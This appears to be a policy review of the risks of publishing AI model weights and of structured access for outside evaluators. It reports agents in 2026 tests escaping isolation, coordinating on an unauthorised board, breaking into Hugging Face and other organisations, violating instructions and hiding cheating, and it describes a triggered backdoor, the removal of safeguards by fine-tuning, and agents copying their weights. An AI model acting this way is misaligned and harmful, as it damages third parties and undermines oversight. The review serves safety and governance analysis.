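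Deployment risk includes what Seger and colleagues call the proliferation of unresolved flaws. Products built on a published model inherit its flaws, and well-meaning users can add new ones. Fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and *Beyond the Binary* warns that standard tests often miss the change. Users may also download a tampered copy. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes how ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open model from Alibaba. The altered model leaked a software project's credentials when a certain trigger appeared.

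The danger grows when a model acts on its own. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through a task in many steps. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes a scale of autonomy from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or create further agents. It would keep systems at levels 3 and 4 from public download even if their capability scores alone would allow it, because autonomy multiplies the damage from a single misuse or malfunction.

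### How the risk outlasts the release

Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't recall them. It can publish a corrected version, but Seger and colleagues note that nobody can make users switch, and users may not want to. Updates to ordinary software often fix flaws that could hurt the user, whereas a safety update to a model may remove something the user wants, such as the ability to make nude art with an image generator.

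The developer also can't see how people use the copies. In 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic could discover this partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, and used what it found to strengthen its safeguards. The developer of an open model has only indirect evidence. Tse and colleagues suggest looking for abuse of similar hosted models and examining altered versions that people post publicly, but neither would reveal what someone does on a private machine.

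Anyone who holds the weights can also alter or remove the model's safeguards, as Microsoft and NVIDIA acknowledge in a joint paper that Help Net Security describes. Both companies, along with Google and dozens of other firms, nevertheless signed a July letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

Finally, later discoveries can make an old model more dangerous. Seger and colleagues write that people sometimes bring out new abilities in a model many months after its release, for instance by writing better prompts or connecting it to other software. ChemCrow, which joined a language model to 17 chemistry tools, helped expert chemists but also lowered the barriers for non-experts. Safety methods invented after a release cannot protect copies already in circulation. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, adds that help with biological weapons would be just as deadly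 in 2035 as it is today.

A model can also become less dangerous over time. If defenders fix the software flaws it can find, it becomes less useful to hackers. This probably helps less with biological threats, because protecting people from a disease takes longer than patching software.

### When the results arrive too late

If developers publish a model so that outsiders can evaluate it, the results arrive after a step that nobody can reverse. Suppose outside scientists show, a month after release, that a model gives real help with making a pathogen. Developers can use the finding when they build the next model, but people already have copies of the dangerous one, and attackers may learn from the finding which model to look for. *Beyond the Binary* warns that people may recognise a dangerous level of capability only after someone has released and misused a model that has it.

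Tse and colleagues' framework shows how few options remain after a model is published. If a model crosses one of the framework's red lines before publication, the developer suspends the release. If the developer discovers the problem afterwards, the rest of society has to respond, for example through companies that check orders for synthetic DNA. Tse and colleagues also warn that a series of releases can add up to a substantial risk even if each looks acceptable on its own.

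Whether to test a model before publishing it depends on four quantities. Let p be the probability that the model is seriously dangerous, H the harm that publishing it would then cause, q the probability that tests before release would reveal the danger, and D the benefit people lose while they wait. Testing first prevents an expected harm of q × p × H, so if we ignore false alarms, it is worthwhile when qpH is greater than D. With invented numbers, if there is a 2 per cent chance of 1,000 units of harm and the tests catch half of all dangerous models, testing first is worthwhile as long as people lose less than 10 units of benefit by waiting.

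Supporters of publication can argue that q is low because a company's own tests miss a great deal, so testing first prevents little harm. Publication may raise the chance that someone finds the danger, but only after exposing everyone to it. Outsiders can raise q only if the developer gives them access to the model before release.

Even a good test before release covers only one model, and people may go on to use many altered versions of it. *MAIAM* argues that a pass for the original gives little evidence about the altered versions. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced team could make. This is a better test, but its result still depends on how hard the testers try.

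### Agents that broke into real systems

The clearest evidence on deployment risk comes from tests in 2026 that went wrong. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Instead, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR, an outside organisation that tests AI systems, reported these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) and concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked.

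According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and then began containing them.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

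Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition, though it notes that they violated instructions and covered up cheating. Its two authors, who claim no special knowledge of AI, add that software doesn't need to be autonomous to do terrible damage. The argument from deployment risk doesn't depend on volition either, because the break-in happened whatever the explanation.

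People who want to withhold weights see these incidents as examples of what capable agents can do when containment fails. OpenAI controlled the machines its agents ran on, so it could eventually trace the attack and stop it. Someone who runs a published model may keep no records and have no security team, and the developer could not shut the model down.

But the evidence is indirect, because the agents ran on the companies' own closed models and few private users could afford to run 1,200 agents at once. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they find no substantial evidence that publishing a model raises that risk more than a closed release does, and the incidents do not contradict this finding.

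These failures can also support the opposite conclusion. They happened inside closed companies, which suggests that outsiders need to see more of what goes on there. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the most urgent danger is AI that helps build ever more powerful AI. danielms contends that current open models are not capable enough to do this, while the leading companies' internal models are far ahead and the companies will not regulate themselves. The post calls for a halt to frontier development, which would not require a ban on open weights. danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models.

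Open models were also useful after the attack. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used them to investigate because the safeguards on advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, misclassified its reverse-engineering work as an attempted exploit.

The two readings conflict only if outsiders cannot get access unless the weights are published. Publication would have been of limited use here, because investigators needed the agents' messages and the details of the test to understand the attack, and these do not come with a model's weights.

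### Releasing in stages and studying smaller models

Withholding weights has costs, as Seger recognises. She said that the clearest argument for open models was to prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep some of the benefits of publication while reducing its risks.

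One option is staged release, which OpenAI used for GPT-2. In Seger and colleagues' version, a developer offers increasingly large versions of a model through an API, studying how people use each one before offering the next. If the developer has to keep adding safeguards, that is a strong sign that publishing the weights would lead to misuse, because anyone with the weights could easily get around those safeguards. The developer may lose customers to rivals while it waits, unless regulation makes the rivals wait too.

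Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the company, report that vetted security partners tested the model first and that wider API access followed. Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. That was the right order, but it didn't settle whether publishing the weights was safe. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic argued in late September that GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. Neither company is neutral, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Z.AI publishes open ones.

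Scientists can also begin with smaller models, which cost less to run and are usually less dangerous to publish. Smaller models are enough to answer many questions, but not to study abilities that only large models have. Seger and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a small model on a large one's answers does not reliably give it those abilities. Tests on small models may also understate the effect of removing safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between a model's dangerous capabilities with and without its safeguards widens as models get larger.

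In 2023 Seger and colleagues had another reason not to publish the largest models at first, because methods for studying a model's internals were too immature to use on them and publishing them would have added little to that research. This reason weakens as the methods improve.

### Filtering the training data

A developer might instead publish a model that has never learned the most dangerous facts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach. The team came from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and Stella Biderman had the original idea, so the work came partly from people who want models to be open.

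The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, or small pieces of text. They trained one on all the data. For the others, they first removed documents that might teach dangerous biology. A program checked every document against a list of terms, such as "pathogen", and flagged any document that contained at least two. In the stricter version, the team dropped every flagged document, more than 8 per cent of the total. In the other, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the final stage of training and let the harmless ones through. The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

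To measure what the models had learned, the team used a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that are related to weapons but fairly harmless. Someone who always chose the longest of the four answers would get 46 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore left out questions that three other models had answered correctly from the choices alone. They also ran a harder test in which the models never saw the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The researchers observed no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

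The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, as someone who had downloaded them might, by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted learning it, and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the added safeguards, but it did not restore the missing knowledge to the filtered models.

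In absolute terms, though, 300 million tokens is not much. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and an attacker who could do that could probably do more. The researchers suspect finding good training material would be harder, since the questions and related documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. Their models were also weak for their size, and multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

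Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics helped, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The researchers note that anyone who can look up the information may not need the model much, though this is less reassuring if the model can explain a difficult paper to a beginner. They also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, but this brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores.

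Other researchers have worked on the weaknesses of filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies the main difficulty as labelling harmful text accurately in such large collections. It describes methods that concentrate dangerous knowledge in particular weights during training so that the developer can remove those weights. These methods can work even when the developer has identified only half of the harmful examples. Filtering out whole documents also discards useful text, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens.

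Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined data filtering with active suppression, repeatedly adjusting a model during training to make it worse at predicting medical text, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning as one trained with filtering alone to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. It had just 1 billion weights, so the result may not hold for much larger models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, still describe research on safety tools for open-weight models as limited, and list 16 unsolved problems.

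Releasing a filtered model also does less for outside evaluation if the developer keeps an unfiltered one for its own customers, because outside scientists still can't examine the model that contains the dangerous knowledge.

Filtering works best against dangers that depend on specific facts, so it does more to prevent misuse than to reduce deployment risk. O'Brien and colleagues found that it did not consistently protect models against attempts to make them comply with harmful requests. They suspect that such tendencies, unlike scientific knowledge, don't depend on precise information that a filter could remove. An agent that breaks into another company's servers probably relies on general skill in programming and planning, which a developer could hardly filter out without making the model much less useful.

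## The case for giving vetted scientists access without publishing the weights

Some people treat outside study of a model and public release of its weights as separate decisions, though supporters and opponents of publication often treat them as one. A developer can let scientists record a model's activations without publishing its weights. Those who separate the two decisions don't want companies to be the only judges of their own models, but they also take the risks of publication seriously.

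Rowan Zellers, who helped build Grover, doubted that limiting access to vetted scientists could prevent misuse without hindering research on defences. Whether he was right depends on how much of the model scientists need to see and how much a developer can show them without handing over the weights.

### Sharing a tool without sharing the file

In *Structured Access* (2022), Shevlane argued that the debate about publication had focused too much on which information to share. A model's weights are information that people can copy, but they are also a tool when run on a suitable computer. A developer can let people use the tool in limited ways without giving them the file. Similarly, laboratories that print DNA to order can screen each order for dangerous sequences, and their customers don't need their own printers.

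Publishing only some of the information works less well. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often produced offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them full use of it. Shevlane concluded that no amount of information would let a user do only good things with a model. People who receive the information can also pass it on.

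Structured access depends on two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what purpose. The developer can build them into the model, for example by training it to refuse some requests, or into the developer's own procedures, such as vetting applicants. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model, or building their own version, to escape the use controls. A developer needs both, since a trained refusal offers little protection against someone who can train it away. Shevlane considered adding such controls to copies that run on users' own machines, for instance by encrypting the weights so that they work only with a secret key. He thought this would be difficult compared with keeping the model on the developer's servers.

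Shevlane suggested two ways for outsiders to study a model's internals. A researcher could send the developer an analysis program, and the developer would run it on the model and return the results. Alternatively, approved researchers could get deeper access through the developer's interface if they agreed not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. He left open how deep this access could safely go, and whether researchers could study single neurons or only whole layers.

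One objection to structured access is that it leaves the developer with too much power. Shevlane replied that publication doesn't distribute that power either, because people who download a model can use it as they like but gain no say in how anyone else uses it. He thought that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access and require developers to allow a minimum of outside study. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a post from the Centre for the Governance of AI, likewise suggests that a neutral third party could decide which uses to permit. These proposals answer the objection only if someone other than the developer actually makes the decisions.

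### What scientists need to see

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to find out how much access safety research requires. They reviewed published papers to see what access each kind of research had used, and interviewed AI researchers about what they lacked. They sorted access into five categories:

- sampling, which means sending the model prompts and collecting its answers, perhaps with their probabilities
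- fine-tuning the model
- inspecting its internals, such as weights, activations and gradients
- modifying those internals
- related material, such as training data, copies saved during training, and "model families", which are sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as size.

Most evaluations at the time studied only what models did, so researchers could run them by sampling a model's outputs, preferably after some fine-tuning. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model produces its answers, often required researchers to inspect and modify the model's internals. The interviewees agreed that mature interpretability methods would be especially valuable for evaluation, but disagreed about how attainable they were.

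The finding that sampling was enough for most evaluations calls for some caution, because researchers design tests around the access they have. The interviewees also said they had dropped projects for lack of suitable models, and a count of what published papers used leaves those projects out. Researchers also told Bucknall and Trager that they often couldn't explain their results because they didn't know how the developer had built or trained the model.

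Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build "research APIs" for trusted researchers. Researchers could use these to fine-tune models, study model families, get more information about each model, and keep using older versions after newer ones come out. They could also see the probabilities behind each answer and choose how the model picks the next piece of text. Developers could provide all of this while keeping the weights on their own servers.

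An evaluator who can see a model's token probabilities can calculate how likely it is to give a particular forbidden answer without waiting for the answer to appear. For an answer n tokens long, the probability is P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is the probability of one token given everything before it. If P is 1 in 100,000, an evaluator who sees only outputs will need 100,000 attempts, on average, to see the answer once. Calculating P is less useful when the model could express the same forbidden content in countless ways, because the evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of all of them.

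Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also asks developers for stable versions and a structured access programme. It adds that developers should promise not to punish good-faith research and should offer fast-track appeals to researchers blocked by a company's moderation. These protections would partly address Stella Biderman's complaint that companies suspend the accounts of people who test their models' limits. Mozilla also wants policymakers to create an access programme with an independent mediator, so that researchers don't depend entirely on the developer's goodwill.

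### Testing a model that nobody else has

If outside scientists have to wait for a developer to publish the weights, they can start work only once everyone has the model. If the developer gives vetted scientists access earlier, they can test the model before release, or while only the developer's own staff are using it.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) explains that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, unlike a car or a toy, which mainly endangers the people who buy it. Thieves could steal the weights, and employees could secretly misuse the model. An AI agent could also pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside machines. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of this. METR wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities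 before they use a model widely in-house, and to let independent experts examine their precautions. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began in one of OpenAI's own tests, which supports METR's general point that a model can do harm without being published.

METR criticises closed-door testing by a few chosen organisations for neglecting the benefits of openness, and it does not argue that vetted access is the only way to examine such models. But while only the developer has a model, outsiders need the developer's permission to test it. METR acknowledges that keeping a model's existence or capabilities secret provides some security through obscurity. It still wants companies to disclose dangerous capabilities, though not necessarily immediately, and compares this to how researchers report software flaws.

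AI companies can have a model for months before releasing it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard in a mathematics competition but would not come out for months. According to the article, companies will probably keep more models to themselves as those models get better at AI research, because releasing them would help competitors. The article suggests that CAISI, the US government centre that tests models under voluntary agreements, should test them earlier in development. Security firms could also use the months before release to find and fix software flaws that a new model can exploit.

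*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, warns of a growing "model access gap" between a company's employees and safety researchers outside it. It mainly argues that outside researchers should be able to use the best models for safety research. A short test before release would do little to provide that access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, similarly distinguishes evaluators' access from that of governments and of cybersecurity specialists who use models to defend systems. A developer could serve one of these groups well and still neglect the others.

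### Access, information and time

An evaluator with deep access may still learn little if nobody explains how the model works or if the deadline is too short. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) therefore separately consider access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

Black-box access can include versions of a model without refusals or filters, as well as its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This reasoning can help an evaluator tell whether the model was unable to do a task or chose not to. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access. With white-box access, evaluators can also write their own training objectives, and there is evidence that they find problems that output tests miss.

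Developers can give evaluators information about the training data, how the model is set up for users, the results of internal tests, and the safeguards. An evaluator who has read the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, can check whether the model failed a task because those instructions told it to. Internal test reports can also show that a company tested its model only with the safeguards on, which makes the model look safer than it would be if someone got past them. Developers can share much less than this, as when OpenAI once only assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

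Evaluators need time to adapt their tests to each new model, fix what goes wrong and run the tests again. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious weaknesses.

European rules gave the team a reason to define these terms more precisely. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but the Code doesn't specify what kind of access that means. It mentions three standards a developer might meet. "Best practice" means the accepted methods among developers that best assess and reduce serious risks, "the state of the art" means the forefront of research and technology, and "more innovative" methods go beyond that. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for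 each standard.

| Level | What evaluators get | What it allows | When it may be suitable | Standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access before release, including chains of thought and versions without refusals or filters; basic information; at least 20 business days | Basic assurance and discovery of obvious weaknesses | Minor updates, or new models that pose little systemic risk | "Best practice" |
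| AL2 | Everything in AL1, plus fine-tuning, probabilities, the filters' responses and details of internal test methods; at least 20 business days | More reliable estimates of capability and more targeted tests of safeguards | Models with significant jumps in capability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | Everything in AL2, plus activations, gradients, custom training objectives, direct access to the filters, full internal test reports and a detailed account of the training data; more than 20 business days | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk | Models with very large jumps in capability, or cases where the decision to deploy depends on the results | "More innovative" |

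The team matched the levels to the Code's standards using its own interpretation, and reaching the first or second standard doesn't guarantee that a developer complies with the Code. The team also had to rely on public information, so some companies may give evaluators more access than it knew about.

Evaluators have had much less time than any of these levels requires. Under the Code, at least 20 business days (four working weeks) is appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found no company that had given evaluators more than the 20-day minimum. Even the lowest level, which is supposed to represent accepted practice, requires about four times as long as Anthropic allowed in these two cases.

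The access also falls short of the highest level. Charnock and colleagues say that outside evaluators have used white-box methods on open models but not yet on closed ones. They think developers could offer AL2 now, since companies have already provided most of its parts at some point. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their filters and details of how the safeguards worked.

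Giving evaluators more of one resource, such as time, model access or documents, can partly make up for less of another. If a developer can spare only a week, access to the model's output probabilities lets evaluators reach firmer conclusions from fewer samples. But a week is too short to make use of a large pile of documents. And some flaws, such as a hidden backdoor, are very hard to find from outputs alone, even with the whole training set.

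### How outsiders can study a model they don't hold

The simplest arrangement is a special API. The evaluator sends a request, such as "record the activations in layer 20 while the model reads this text", and the developer's servers run it and return the numbers. The evaluator can work from anywhere while the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the developer can limit how much data is sent out. This is close to what Shevlane proposed, though researchers can follow up an unexpected result more easily if they can send requests one at a time than if they have to submit a finished program.

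An API still lets the developer see every test, which is a problem if the evaluator doesn't want the company to train its next model on the questions. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer's processor, could help by running the evaluator's test on the developer's model without either side reading the other's material. Both sides receive only the results they agreed to share. A zero-knowledge proof could also let a developer prove mathematically how it calculated a score without revealing the weights. These tools are not yet ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues say that the tools need to handle large computations more efficiently, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

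Evaluators can examine the most sensitive material on the developer's premises. Banks, drug companies and other regulated businesses already manage outside inspectors with methods such as background checks, escorts and rooms where visitors can read documents but not take them away. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would work inside the companies.

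Ordinary security practices address much of the remaining risk of giving outside scientists access. Under the principle of least privilege, an evaluator's account gives access only to what the task requires. The account can expire automatically on an agreed date, and logs can record which files the evaluator opened. A company can divide the work so that no single evaluator sees everything. Contracts, including non-disclosure agreements, set out what evaluators may do with what they learn.

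API access and contracts address different risks. With API access, the weights stay with the developer, but evaluators could still tell others how a filter works. A contract can forbid that disclosure, though it won't stop a hacker who steals an evaluator's password.

### What could go wrong

In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA, a language model, to researchers it had approved. The full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the case as an example of accidental exposure. The leak is a good reason not to send copies of a model to a large group of researchers, however carefully the developer has vetted them. It is weaker evidence against structured access, because Meta's researchers received the files themselves.

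Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for RUSI after three workshops with evaluators, AI companies and security specialists. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project. The report lists seven risks of outside access. An attacker might steal the model, learn enough about its training to build a similar one, alter it, or get past its safeguards. Someone might also expose the model by accident, steal an evaluator's login, or use an account that should have expired.

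Black-box access still carries some risks. Someone can distill a model by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model to imitate them. In 2025 OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this through OpenAI's API. Ordinary customers can attempt distillation too, so an evaluator with the same access adds little to the danger. The risk increases if the developer lifts the evaluator's usual request limits or provides a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. A dishonest evaluator could use that version to plan a cyberattack.

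Grey-box access can reveal how the developer built the model. The last layer turns h internal numbers into a score for each of the possible next tokens, which may number 100,000 or more. The lists of scores can vary in only h independent ways, however many prompts an evaluator tries. An evaluator who collects enough lists can count those ways to find h, one measure of the model's size. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could find such details from log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. With activations and gradients, an evaluator might recover some of the weights.

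An honest evaluator can also leak secrets. In August 2025 Google reported that hackers had stolen the digital keys connecting a chatbot to many companies' Salesforce customer records, and had used them to copy large volumes of data. An evaluator with weak security could give attackers a similar way in. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

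Nobody has measured how often such incidents happen during evaluations. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical, that companies disclose few incidents, and that their examples don't necessarily involve evaluators. They conclude that developers should match their precautions to the risk of each test rather than impose blanket restrictions. Charnock and colleagues also consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, and think APIs, contracts and the other measures can probably deal with the risks.

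Outside access also takes up staff time. Staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, and the release may have to wait until the tests are finished. The model may also change during a four-week test, so the results no longer describe the version the public gets. Charnock and colleagues recommend appointing one employee to coordinate each evaluation and using common standards, so the two sides don't have to renegotiate every detail each time.

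They also argue that the benefits of deeper access might outweigh its drawbacks, since companies already pay for outside assessments that no law requires. This is weak evidence, because it shows only that companies find their present, mostly shallow arrangements worthwhile. They might judge a month of white-box access differently. The comparison with other industries is also limited, because a developer can't undo the theft of its weights the way a bank can change its passwords and compensate its customers after a leak.

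Common standards will also need shared definitions of each access level. Hurel and colleagues adopt the labels AL1 to AL3 but assign some items to different levels than Charnock and colleagues do. Charnock and colleagues let an evaluator see the system prompt and the raw chain of thought at AL1, whereas Hurel and colleagues include them only at AL2. A developer that withholds both could therefore claim to offer AL1 under Hurel and colleagues' scheme but not under the other.

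### Widening access in steps

A developer can restrict access temporarily, starting with a few vetted evaluators and admitting more people as it learns what the model can do. Kembery and Reed (2024) argue in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* that developers should write down in advance how they will make these choices. They found that existing decisions were often improvised and hard for outsiders to follow. OpenAI's safety framework, for instance, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for deciding whom to trust.

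Kembery and Reed propose a grid. The rows list groups of users: governments and their AI institutes, trusted auditors, other researchers, and the public. The columns list kinds of access, from a chat window through sampling and fine-tuning APIs to a download of the weights. In each box, the developer records whether the evidence suggests that this access would be safe and beneficial for this group, suggests the opposite, or needs to be supplemented by more research. The developer also commits to conditions for granting and withdrawing each kind of access. If the evidence is unclear, the developer can closely monitor how a group uses the model through an API before deciding. Kembery and Reed urge special caution with downloads. They admit that there is little evidence about how much risk each kind of access adds, so many boxes would be hard to fill in.

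Kembery and Reed leave the decisions in their grid to the developer, whereas *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would give them to independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes. It divides AI systems into three tiers. Systems for learning would have limited capability and could have open weights. Users of systems for research and development would have to register and identify themselves, and the more capable systems would have tighter controls. Frontier systems would be available only to vetted organisations, under agreements that require every use to be recorded, and could not be downloaded publicly. Auditors would have structured access to systems in both upper tiers.

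*Beyond the Binary* suggests an intermediate step for frontier models that are too risky to publish but clearly valuable to science. Credentialed researchers could download them, much as approved scientists can obtain sensitive medical data from the UK Biobank. This depends on every recipient keeping the files safe, which did not happen with LLaMA. The report also proposes sandboxes, closed computing environments where researchers can experiment with a model without direct access to its weights. Sandboxes avoid this problem, but someone has to pay to build, run and monitor them.

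*Beyond the Binary* also accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier of open release. Outsiders could then study them only under controlled access, and most of the world might never be able to use them.

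## Whether the lesson from software applies to AI models

Both sides of the dispute over publishing weights have borrowed from computer security. EleutherAI defended publication with the field's slogan against obscurity, and OpenAI defended a delay with the field's term "responsible disclosure". In 2020 Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, both then at the University of Oxford, examined whether ideas that work for disclosing software flaws also work for AI research, which they defined as anything a team might publish, from a basic insight to code and trained weights.

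Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether a disclosure gives more help to people who would misuse the research or to people who would protect against that misuse. They left out other benefits of openness, such as economic growth, scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories. A disclosure that makes misuse more likely could therefore still be worthwhile.

### What determines who gains from a disclosure

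Swire's model rates how much a disclosure helps attackers and defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework has five main factors that affect how large that help is.

Counterfactual possession is the chance that someone would get the knowledge without the disclosure. Attackers might discover it themselves or learn it from each other, and if they share freely, only one of them has to discover it. Defenders might also know already, in which case an announcement helps them little. A warning helps them more when a system has many hidden weaknesses than when there is one obvious way to misuse a technology.

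People also differ in their ability to use what they learn. Attackers have to find the research, understand it and obtain whatever else an attack requires. A publication may contain everything they need or only a small part of it. Defensive knowledge can help attackers too, since they can learn from a detector's design what to avoid.

The other three factors concern the defence. The first is how many more people will work on a fix because of the disclosure. The second is whether an effective fix exists. A small change may remove the weakness, but the weakness may also be fundamental to the system, and some attacks can overwhelm any defence. The third is how hard it is to spread the fix. The owner of a website can repair it once for everybody, but a new kind of lock has to be installed in every door.

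The first two factors together determine which attackers gain most. If u is the chance that a group could use the published knowledge and k is the chance that it would have had the knowledge anyway, publication adds roughly u × (1 − k) to the group's chance of being able to attack. In an invented example, an amateur with u = 0.05 and k = 0 gains 0.05, a government agency with u = 1 and k = 0.9 gains 0.1, and a skilled criminal gang with u = 0.8 and k = 0.1 gains 0.72.

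Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. People in it can apply the knowledge but can't discover it themselves. The zone extends upwards when only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, because even very capable attackers would depend on publication. It extends downwards when applying the knowledge takes almost no skill, as with ready-made code for breaking into a computer.

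The weights of a frontier model may be useful to an unusually wide range of people. Very few organisations can train such a model, so almost everyone else would gain from a copy. A capable model can also supply some of the skill that its user lacks, although the user still needs suitable hardware.

### Locks, viruses and bombs

A programmer can often write a patch for a software flaw within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install updates automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, because finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Under this framework, Shevlane and Dafoe think these facts make a reasonable case for publishing software flaws, at least after the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

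Physical locks are harder to fix than software. In many offices and apartment buildings, each tenant's key opens one door and a master key opens them all. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out the master key from a single ordinary key. He said there was no simple and completely effective remedy except to stop using master keys, which would mean changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the customs of computer security, where repairs are much faster.

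For some viruses, there may be no good fix to distribute. Research on how to make a new virus can help defenders if it leads to a vaccine in reasonable time, but scientists still have no vaccine for HIV after decades of work. Publishing such research gives attackers something they can use, even though defenders may be unable to counter it.

Nuclear engineering is the most extreme of the comparisons. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether scientists in the 1960s should have published research on enriching uranium. Publication would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities without helping either protect its own. A centrifuge blueprint doesn't help people who design bunkers, because what they need to know is how large the explosion will be. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that nuclear weapons can deter an attack, but that is different from being able to stop one.

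### Why AI seemed harder to defend against than software

Shevlane and Dafoe doubt the software analogy mainly because AI often exploits the way people live and work together. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting the fact that people recognise each other by voice. Nobody can patch that habit, and people would lose something useful if they gave it up. Some researchers suggested warning the public about machine-written text, but people who learn to distrust what they read may also stop believing things that are true.

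Automatic detection is an alternative, and publishing a model can help people build detectors. But attackers can use a detector too. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced the Grover model, reports that removing the articles a detector caught left ones that were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many new examples. A detector may also be impractical even if it works. Catching a fake executive on the phone would mean monitoring private calls, paying for the computing and dealing with false alarms about real people.

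The likely defenders may not need the publication, since companies such as Facebook employ many AI researchers and could discover a good deal on their own. Some attackers, such as certain governments, could too, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, because many others have less talent and computing power.

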